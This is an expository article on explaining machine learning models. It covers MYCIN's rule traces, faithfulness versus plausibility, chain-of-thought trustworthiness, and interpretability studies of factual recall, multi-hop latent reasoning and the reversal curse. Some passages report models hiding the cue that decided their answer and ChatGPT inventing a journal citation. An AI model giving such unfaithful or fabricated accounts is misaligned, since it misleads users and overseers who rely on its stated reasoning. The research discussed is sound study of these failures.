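# What explaining a machine learning model requires, and whether its stated reasoning reflects its computation

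## What an explanation of a model's answer must contain

Explaining a machine learning model means saying how or why it produced a particular output. This is seldom hard in principle for ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the steps and another programmer can read them. A machine learning model instead gets its behaviour from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that these numbers encode. Researchers who try to explain such models call their field explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability.

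Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a fluent explanation of almost any answer they give. But that explanation is another output of the same model, and it may read well without describing what produced the answer.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. Generating a paragraph takes about a hundred rounds.

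Each round passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical large model. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token, transforms these lists and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the numbers that determine the transformations. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the numbers the layers compute while processing a particular input. General knowledge from training, such as the fact that Paris is in France, must be stored in the weights, and whatever the model works out about the current question must pass through the activations. Neither kind of number is labeled, so an engineer with full access to the model can print all of them and still not know what they represent.

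Researchers have two main techniques for getting past this. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the patient in a medical question is a child. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy chosen activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. Patching is one kind of intervention, a deliberate change to a model's input, text, activations or weights to see what the answer depends on.

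Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. The written steps become input for every later token, so the model can use them to reach its answer, but it can also ignore them. A model writes a self-explanation after the answer, when someone asks how it got there, so the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. Stated reasoning is the broader term for any account in words that a model gives of how it reaches or reached an answer.

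### Four meanings of "explain"

Suppose someone asks a language model whether a six-year-old with an infection can take the antibiotic tetracycline, and the model answers no. A person who then asks for an explanation might want any of four things.

The person might want a trace, the record of the steps that the system took. For a language model, the complete trace would list every activation at every layer, and nobody could read it. The person might instead want the causes of the answer, meaning the factors that would have changed it had they been different. These may include the child's age, a leading phrase in the question, or a tendency to answer no whenever children and drugs are mentioned together. The trace contains these causes, but mixed in with many steps that made no difference to the answer.

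A justification gives reasons why the answer is correct, such as that tetracycline discolours growing teeth. This is a fact about medicine rather than about the model, and it would support the answer equally well if the model had answered at random. Or the person may want an account that a listener can use, and what is useful depends on the listener. A parent is content with the sentence about teeth, while an engineer wants to know whether the model would also refuse the drug to a fifteen-year-old.

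Researchers call an account faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer, plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and complete if it mentions every factor that mattered. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued for separating faithfulness from plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Their example was a system with an extra component, trained on reasons people wrote, that writes a reason for each decision. Such training rewards text that resembles a human reason, whether or not it describes what caused the decision. They thought it dangerous to confuse the two properties, and suggested that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation carries legal consequences.

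*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of models that explain their answers about images, stresses that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. An explanation can also be faithful but incomplete, for example if it mentions the child's age but omits the leading phrase, when both affected the answer.

"Faithful" can also describe output that sticks to what the user supplied, such as a summary that adds nothing to the document. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces some of the confusion among researchers to this double use. Faithfulness in the sense that matters for explanation is much easier to define than to measure, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the results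 vary with the task and the model. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

### MYCIN and the true trace

Even a faithful trace that people could read would leave some questions open. The best evidence is MYCIN, a medical program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics. It used if/then rules that the team had drawn from medical experts, rather than a learned model, and it worked backwards through them. To find the organism behind an infection, it looked for rules with a conclusion about organisms and tried to establish their conditions. This led it to further rules, until it reached a condition that only the user could supply and printed a question.

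MYCIN's designers wanted physicians to accept the program, and thought that reasonable explanations mattered for this as well as good advice. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program produced them. During a consultation, MYCIN built a tree with one node for every goal. Each node recorded how the program had pursued that goal, by asking the user or by trying rules, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. The team built the rules from 60 basic elements with English templates, so the program could print any rule as a readable sentence. When the user typed WHY in reply to a question, MYCIN moved one step up the tree and printed the higher goal and the rule that linked it to the question. When the user typed HOW, MYCIN moved down the tree to the rules or the user's earlier answers that had established a condition.

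*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) reproduces a consultation with MYCIN. In question 23, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a compromised host, someone with weakened defences against infection. When the user typed WHY, MYCIN replied that this would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, and printed rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third produced the overall goal, finding the organisms that caused the infection, and rule 543, which Clancey calls the steroids rule.

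The steroids rule has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the type is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is evidence for *E. coli* (with a weight of 0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). MYCIN also listed the first three conditions as already established. The user then answered no to question 23, which ruled out steroids. After the consultation, the user could ask about the same reasoning again. When asked whether it had considered steroids, MYCIN reported that the fourth condition of rule 543 was already false, and when asked a further question, it cited rule 395 and question 23.

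These answers are hard to fault as a report of what the program did, because the rules on the screen were the rules it ran. But Clancey found that the rules conveyed little when he tried to use them to teach medical students in a tutoring program named GUIDON. A student who reads the steroids rule will want to know why steroids should point to *E. coli*. The reason is that steroids impair the immune response, so organisms that normally live in the body, including *E. coli* and its relatives, can get out of control. MYCIN contained none of this. Its rule went straight from the drug to the names of three organisms, and the program didn't even contain the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

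Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, also conclude that MYCIN's responses accurately described part of its reasoning, but that its rules, which the team wrote largely for efficiency, often left out the causal mechanisms. One rule recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with a second drug against *Pseudomonas* infections in the blood. The rule did not include the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other, which is the reason for giving both.

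The tetracycline rule is an even clearer example because it is so short: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay on why this rule was so difficult to understand. He knew what every word meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The reason is that the drug binds in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. That explanation was not in the rule base, so no sequence of WHY queries could have reached it.

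When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, very often they could not, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that these could hardly be steps they had consciously taken. He therefore did not think the experts had concealed anything. The links between the drug and the teeth are the same for every child, so a working doctor need not go through them each time. An explanation of the rule also has no natural stopping point. It can go from the tooth discoloration to the binding of the drug and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Most people stop at the teeth because they already understand why black teeth are undesirable.

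He sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds: support, structure and strategy. Support is the causal or factual knowledge that justifies a rule, such as the effect of steroids on immunity. Structure is the classification that organises the field, for instance into common and unusual causes of meningitis. Strategy is the plan that determines what to investigate next. MYCIN's rule authors had built structure and strategy into their rules without recording them. An author who put "the infection is meningitis" before "the type is bacterial" made the program settle the broader question first, but the program could not explain the order. Elsewhere the order had no meaning, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal by number. A student watching the questions could not tell whether their order was deliberate or just followed the rule numbers.

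The missing justifications also mattered outside the classroom. A doctor who knows why tetracycline is bad for children also knows that it will not kill the patient, whereas the infection might, and can decide to prescribe it after all. "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it," Clancey writes. He adds the case of a form of meningitis that patients normally caught by traveling to the San Joaquin Valley, but which appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after unusual winds carried the organism there. An expert who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of such a case, but a set of rules that holds only the usual associations cannot. On this analysis, a system without the justification for a rule lacks information about where the rule stops applying, and will follow it past that point.

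In 1993 Clancey qualified part of this. He had first thought of the justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct, but he now preferred to call it a design rationale, which should cite the shortcomings that use had exposed in an earlier version of the model. He argued that people can construct any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. This is a much greater concern with systems that write rationalisations on request.

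### A justification that played no part

Language models have nearly the opposite defect to MYCIN's. A model asked why a young child should not take tetracycline will very likely mention the drug's effect on teeth, because the warning is common in medical text. This is the justification that MYCIN lacked, but the model's stating it is not evidence that the fact about teeth influenced its answer.

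Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical clinical example of this. A model reaches the correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar examples in its training data, then explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine. They attribute the example to their opponents, who think such an explanation is still useful. Every sentence of the explanation may be true, and a doctor can check it against the patient. But the doctor cannot learn from it when the copying will go wrong, for example with a patient who resembles the training examples only superficially.

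Clancey's remark about breaking rules suggests why the basis of a model's answer matters. If the answer rests on the fact about teeth, it should change when that fact doesn't apply, as with an adult, or is outweighed, as with a child whose infection nothing else will cure. If the answer rests only on an association between "child", "tetracycline" and "no", the model may write the same explanation word for word but behave quite differently in unusual cases.

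Training may widen the gap between how plausible an explanation is and how faithful it is to the model's computation. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju argue that current methods put too much weight on plausibility. Developers commonly tune a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rater can judge whether an explanation is clear and convincing, but cannot see whether it is true of the model. The paper conjectures that such training could conflict with faithful self-explanation, and notes that there is no agreed metric for settling the matter.

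### Two standards

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists 16 capabilities for a trustworthy general AI, and the first is explanation. Lenat and Marcus want a system to be able to recount the line of reasoning behind any answer it gives. A user who keeps asking "Why is that?" should reach more and more fundamental knowledge, until the questions end in first principles or in facts that the system takes as given. Every piece of evidence and every rule of thumb in the reasoning should have a known source. The explanation should also leave out what the listener already knows or has no time for.

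MYCIN also let users ask WHY repeatedly, but its answers moved towards the purpose of the consultation, from the compromised host to the steroids to the organism. Lenat and Marcus want repeated questions to reveal the reasons behind each answer, from the ban on tetracycline to its effect on teeth, then to the drug's chemistry, and finally to whoever established it. Asking for the source matters because a language model can fabricate each step of such an explanation. They cite a physician who asked ChatGPT for a reference after receiving an unexpected answer. The model cited a nonexistent article in a real journal and attributed it to people who had published there. The physician discovered that the article did not exist only by looking for it.

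They concede that people seldom hold one another to such a high standard, but defend it for science and for important decisions about things like health and money. Clancey's physicians would have failed it, since they could not justify their own rules. Their failure would not show that the standard is wrong, because there is other evidence of a physician's competence, such as years of cases that colleagues have seen. A patient who trusts the physician is therefore not relying on the explanation alone.

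Barez and colleagues start from language models as they are and ask when a chain of thought deserves trust. Drawing on the philosophy of explanation, they set out three criteria:

- **Sound procedure.** The reasoning has to follow the norms that apply to it, such as logic, the rules of probability or the constraints of law.
- **Causal relevance.** The conclusion has to depend on the stated reasons. If someone can replace an assertion with its opposite and still get the same answer, the assertion was irrelevant.
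- **Completeness.** The text has to disclose all the causal factors that bear on the conclusion.

They count a chain of thought as complete if it gives enough insight into how the model handles the task, even if it does not match the internal computation one to one. If the prompt for their triangle example contains a false note that 5 cm, 12 cm and 13 cm add up to 32 cm, a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning the note. Its derivation is then incomplete because it omits the one thing that decided the answer. Planting such a cue and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it is known as a hint test.

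Under this definition, a chain of thought is faithful only if it meets all of these criteria, including soundness. The more common definition leaves soundness out, with good reason. A model asked for a perimeter might write, "I answered 32 because the prompt gave that figure." If that is true, the model used a poor method but reported the cause of its answer exactly, which is what someone checking the model would most want to read. The relevance criterion also needs care. When an answer has two independent supports, removing either one leaves the answer the same, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the removed assertion had no influence.

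To find out how often researchers take a model's chain of thought at face value, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers, from the end of April 2024 to early June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. Their software picked out the most relevant passages from each paper, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, classified them. By this count, 244 papers used chain of thought in a system or dataset and presented it as making their work interpretable. Another 34 called it interpretable without relying on it in this way. The practice was more common in papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and autonomous vehicles (17 of 27). Only four papers were about law, too few to support a conclusion. The monthly share showed no clear decline.

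These figures are rough because GPT-4o saw only fragments of each paper, and its prompt began by asserting that chain of thought is not interpretable, which is the point in dispute. When the researchers classified the latest 100 papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83%. It seldom found a claim where they had found none (they put that error rate at 5%), so false positives probably do not inflate the total by much. About a quarter seems a fair estimate for the period.

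### The case for simplification

A serious objection to standards like these, raised by philosophers of science, is that every explanation simplifies and some of the best contain deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no room and do not attract one another. No gas is like that, but the law still explains why a tyre's pressure rises as it warms up.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, applies this argument to explainable AI, in reply to critics who had concluded that explanations of opaque models are necessarily false. One of them, Rudin, held that people should stop using such models in high-stakes cases because the explanations "must be wrong". Sullivan argues that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists distort on purpose, which philosophers call idealisation, and the task is to separate idealisation from deception. On this view, a simplified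 account can give adequate understanding of a model without matching it perfectly or even following a similar algorithm. Páez (2020) goes further in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arguing that what is called explanation in present-day AI is not commensurable with explanation in the philosopher's sense, and that people should not wait for a theory of understanding before trying to understand these models.

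Simplification can be harmless. Wallis and Shortliffe built a small prototype that fitted its explanations to the user's expertise on a scale from 1 to 10. They scored each concept in a causal chain for complexity, and the program left out concepts that were too simple or too advanced for the user. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program answered that the gland raises the calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. When asked for more detail, it added that the gland's activity breaks down bone and that the surplus calcium passes into the urine. When a user at level 7 asked about the bone, it named the cells and the chemical signal responsible for the breakdown. Each account leaves out steps, but they all come from the same causal chain that the program itself would follow.

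How much an explanation may leave out or get wrong depends on its purpose. Wallis and Shortliffe name four functions: finding errors in the program, assuring users that its reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them. Even a false account can be enough for some kinds of teaching. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria that eat the glucose. Clancey reports that biologists have discredited this story, but it is still a useful way to remember the sign. Similarly, a pupil learning to calculate a perimeter needs a sound derivation but doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. Agarwal and her co-authors also think the balance between faithfulness and plausibility should depend on the application.

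A false explanation can persuade as well as a true one. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg draw on psychology to list what people use explanations for, including improving their own understanding of a subject, checking someone else's, assigning blame and persuading others. They conclude that explainers have an incentive to be plausible, and that building plausibility into AI explanations is therefore an ethical matter. Finding errors, by contrast, requires a true explanation, because an engineer convinced by a false account of a failure will repair the wrong part.

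So the objection succeeds against anyone who demands that an explanation reproduce the whole computation, but it does much less to defend the textbook explanation of a copied diagnosis. The gas law simplifies what it explains, whereas an account of disease mechanisms describes something other than copying. People who use the gas law also know roughly where it breaks down. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the statistician George Box's maxim, "All models are wrong, but some are useful", and finds that explainable AI neglects the second half, because researchers generally offer a simple approximation of a complex model without testing it properly or establishing where it holds. An approximation that fits one decision can then give false assurance about the next. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly argues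 that accounts researchers construct afterwards for an opaque scientific model can, under suitable conditions, support a general grasp of it as an object of study, but cannot provide explanatory understanding of it.

### Three requirements

These arguments leave three requirements for an explanation, and its use determines how strictly each applies. First, the model must contain the knowledge that justifies the answer. Second, that knowledge must be connected to the answer, so that the answer changes when the knowledge gives reason to change it. MYCIN's tetracycline rule fails these two requirements, whatever its trace shows. Third, the explanation must match the causes of the answer, in as much detail as the listener needs. A language model's writing about teeth is not, by itself, evidence for or against such a match.

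Finally, someone other than the model must be able to check the explanation. The justification is often easy to check. For example, a doctor can look up tetracycline in a handbook. Checking the causes requires an intervention or a record of the computation, and checking the provenance requires a source that exists independently of what the model says.

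## How a language model recalls and combines facts

MYCIN could search all its rules at every step of a consultation, so it could link the compromised host to immunosuppression and then immunosuppression to steroids. A language model cannot search its facts this way, because they are spread across the weights of dozens of layers and the computation for each token goes through these layers only once, from first to last. The model may therefore be unable to use a fact partway through another computation, even if it can state that fact when asked directly.

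A model that completes "The capital of Texas is" with "Austin" may have learned only that sequence of words. To apply the fact, the model must also produce it when the prompt is worded differently, identify Texas as the state whose capital is Austin, and combine the fact with others, for example to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If someone changes the fact inside the model, the answers that depend on it should also change. Models often pass some of these tests and fail others on the same fact.

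### Recalling a single fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two older models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". Given a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (ownership), the model has to supply the attribute (Apple). The models were GPT-2, with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 28 layers and 6 billion. The researchers used about 1,200 sentences for each model and kept only those it completed correctly, so their account describes successful recall.

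Both models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, using several units, called heads, that work side by side. The other part, called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the list of numbers that the token already has:

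x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the token's list after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the contribution from attention and m(ℓ) is the contribution from the MLP. The model computes its prediction from the list at the last token, "by" in this example. Information about Beats Music has to reach that position through attention, because no other part of the model moves information between tokens. The researchers therefore blocked attention from the last position to particular words, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell.

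The researchers found that recall has three steps. In the first, the MLPs in the early layers add a large amount of information about the subject at the last token of its name, whether or not the sentence calls for it. To see this, the researchers converted the activations at that position into a ranking of words, using the same conversion the model applies after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. The researchers then measured what share of the top 50 words, excluding common ones, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off the MLPs in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 cut it by about 88% on average, while switching off attention cut it by less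 than 30%.

Information about the relation then moves to the last position. Blocking information from the words outside the subject's name reduced the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. This effect appeared in earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject.

Finally, attention extracts the attribute. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. For 68% of the sentences in GPT-2, attention in at least one layer sent the last position an update whose top word was the model's eventual answer. That word had ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject, so attention had selected it from many candidates. Extraction also depended on the enrichment, becoming up to 50% less frequent when the researchers gave attention the subject's activations from early layers.

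The evidence suggests that a language model stores each fact in several places. The MLPs in the early layers supply much of the information about the subject, but in 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one attention head also linked the subject directly to the attribute.

The three steps are a simplification. Converting activations into words is only approximate, especially in the early layers, and almost a third of the sentences tested in GPT-2 showed no extraction by attention. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also found that the steps overlap. In sentences such as "Mike Trout plays the sport of", some information about the athlete had already moved into the words "plays the sport" before the last position read them. The main finding, that enrichment happens early and at the subject's name, still matters for everything that follows.

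### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Some questions require a fact about something that the text does not name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. A person would first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt never mentions, and then recall its capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Texas the bridge entity. Latent reasoning means combining the two facts inside the network, without writing the intermediate step.

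To look for this step, the researchers approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million features, patterns of activation that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features strengthened which others. They found several features that responded to different contexts connected with Texas, rather than one that represented the state. None of these was specific to Dallas or Austin, and the researchers grouped them by hand under the label "Texas". In the traced computation, the features for Dallas activated this group, while the word "capital" activated another group that makes the names of capital cities more likely. Together, the two groups raised the probability of "Austin".

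The tracing relied on an approximation of the model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas group became inactive, but the group for naming a capital stayed active. The model's most likely completions became the capitals of other states, including Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

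They also replaced Texas. A prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" had shown them which features stood for California. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas group and switched on the California features. The model answered "Sacramento", with a probability of 97%, although the prompt still asked about Dallas. Other replacements worked in the same way:

| Replacement for Texas | Answer | Probability |
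|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% |

The researchers had to amplify the new features eightfold for the three places outside the United States, compared with twofold for California and Georgia. They suggest that the features for the foreign places may fit less naturally into a computation about states.

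Putting California in place of Texas produced "Sacramento", which should not have happened if the model had only memorised the sentence with its ending. But the tracing also revealed a direct connection from the Dallas features to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, leaves out this shortcut and presents the answer as a combination of independent facts instead of a memorised response. The full paper concludes that the model used both the shortcut and the route through Texas.

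The replacements show that the Texas step can control the answer, but they don't measure how much it contributed to the original 98%. The researchers pushed the Texas features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which is a stronger change than removing them. Lindsey and colleagues also selected this example from their successes. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they offer their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as an estimate of how common they are.

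### How often models combine two facts

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same two steps in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. It used 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge entity, which links the two facts, is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is Lula.

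For the first hop, they measured how strongly the activations at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to the name Stevie Wonder. They converted those activations into word probabilities and used the log probability of the first token of his name as the score. They then compared prompts that led to him with prompts that did not, such as one with "Thriller" in place of "Superstition". In the later layers, the prompt that led to Stevie Wonder scored higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

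To test the second hop, they altered the activations to raise this score. If the model was using the bridge entity, its output should then move closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The output moved closer in 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Larger models did clearly better on the first hop but hardly any better on the second.

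The results varied widely across prompt types. For up to 23% of the types, both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases, so a model may reliably combine some kinds of facts but not others. The scores don't directly measure whether the model answered correctly. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of a two-step route even where another route mainly determined the output, and they thought their narrow definition might miss computation spread over several layers and tokens.

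Counting correct answers has a different problem, because a model can get them from shortcuts like the one from Dallas to Austin. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" only because her name and the country's often appear together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

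Inventing the facts gives even tighter control, because no earlier text could contain the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asking questions that required combining two of them. The models answered accurately when they wrote out the steps, but failed when they had to answer without writing anything down. They could succeed without written steps when one fact was made up and the other was a real one from their original training. So the failure depends partly on how a model learned a fact, and results from a brief round of extra training may underestimate what it can do with facts it has seen many times.

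### Why the order of layers matters

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reason for such failures. Given a prompt such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model's early layers identify the performer as John Lennon, and later layers start to retrieve his spouse's name only after that. By then, the computation may have passed the layers that hold the fact about Yoko Ono.

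If the prompt contains the name John Lennon, the early MLPs add related facts to the name's representation, and attention can then pick out the spouse. If the network identifies John Lennon only in its middle layers, the early layers have already processed other words. The model then cannot retrieve his spouse unless the later layers also hold that fact in a usable form, even though it would easily complete "The spouse of John Lennon is".

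Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts were also used in two-hop questions. After long training, the models answered new two-hop questions perfectly if both facts had been used in such questions during training. Accuracy also improved if only the second fact had been. If the second fact had not been, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

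By the fifth layer, the model had completed the first hop by identifying the bridge entity. The researchers could replace the entity's activations with those for the same entity from another question and still get the right answer. The difficulty was in the second hop, which requires the upper layers to start from an entity and find another one related to it. Training on single facts never requires this, because the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output word. The researchers confirmed that a simple linear formula could reproduce this conversion almost exactly.

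Zhang and colleagues' explanation differs slightly from that of Biran and colleagues, who suggest that the later layers may not hold the fact. Zhang and colleagues find that those layers have not learned to use it on an entity that the model identifies partway through its computation. In both accounts, the weights contain the fact, but the model can't use it where it is needed.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy also supports their diagnosis. They made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four and ran the activations through the network twice. On the second pass, the bridge entity found on the first pass entered the bottom layers, where the model looks up single facts. The model then succeeded on every type of two-hop question, including those with unpractised facts.

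An ordinary language model can get a second pass through its layers by writing down an intermediate answer. Once it has written "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name is part of the input, and the computation for the following tokens starts again at the first layer. The model can then recall Lennon's spouse as if the user had supplied his name.

### Where newer models stand

Models have become much better at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested models with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model had to answer immediately. Each question links facts arbitrarily, so its starting point and answer are unlikely to have appeared together in a training text. Always guessing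 the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by writing the beginning of the model's reply himself, and he marked a reply wrong if it came back with reasoning. He sees a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the software reporting it, which would inflate its score.

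The scores also depend on the text around the question. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the figures above when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. Without them, Gemini fell to 46% on two-hop questions and Opus 4 to 17%. The numbers give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, though they carry no information about the answer and add no layers. Opus 4 also did much better on two-hop questions about more familiar facts, scoring 52%.

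Another comparison from the same post separates the number of facts from the need to look them up in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 85.7% of questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. It correctly answered only 7.3% when the question added one more lookup, by asking for the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. We would expect these drops from the account based on layer order, because the network can look up two independent facts side by side but can't look up the element until it has the sum.

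Smaller models can fail even when the prompt supplies the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt contained three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question that required following one such link. Guessing would score 33.3%, and no model reliably did better. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. But when Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the facts it needed and repeated the problem, the model made no mistakes on two or three hops. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that the ability appears only with a great deal of training and remains fragile for some time.

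Some language models can now combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. The best models in Greenblatt's test often did this, but less reliably with each additional hop.

### Facts that work in one direction

A model may even fail to reverse a single fact. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" did not learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team had GPT-4 invent celebrities and descriptions, then paired them at random. The training text always put the name first for some celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description first for others. A model prompted with the second half of such a sentence was no more likely to produce the correct first half than random words.

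A person who has learned the sentence about Daphne Barrington can normally say who directed the film. Whether the model can recall the fact depends on whether the prompt starts with her name or the film's title, which fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall. Training on text that starts with her name teaches the network to add information about the film to its representation of her name, but not to add her name to its representation of the film's title.

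Changing how a model is trained can reduce this failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, with the GLM model family, which learns by filling gaps in text. On one of the reversal tasks, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored zero. A different method of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which also helped considerably. They argue that training on a larger amount of ordinary text will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and even trillions of tokens may state them in only one order.

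### Edited facts and their consequences

Engineers can change a fact in a trained model by adjusting some of its weights, a technique called knowledge editing. Suppose someone edits a model so that it places Dallas in California. If the model derives other answers from this fact, it should now give Sacramento as the capital of the state containing Dallas. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduces the term "ripple effects" for such consequences and a set of tests for them called RippleEdits. Prominent editing methods often failed these tests.

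*MQuAKE* (2023) shows that a language model can recall a new fact but fail to combine it with others. In one experiment, GPT-J was edited to reflect real changes in the world. With every editing method except ordinary fine-tuning, the model was almost perfect when asked for the new fact itself. But on questions that combined the new fact with other facts, the edited models did significantly worse than GPT-J did before the edit. They improved substantially when they wrote out the intermediate facts. Performance on the combined questions declined as the number of simultaneous edits grew.

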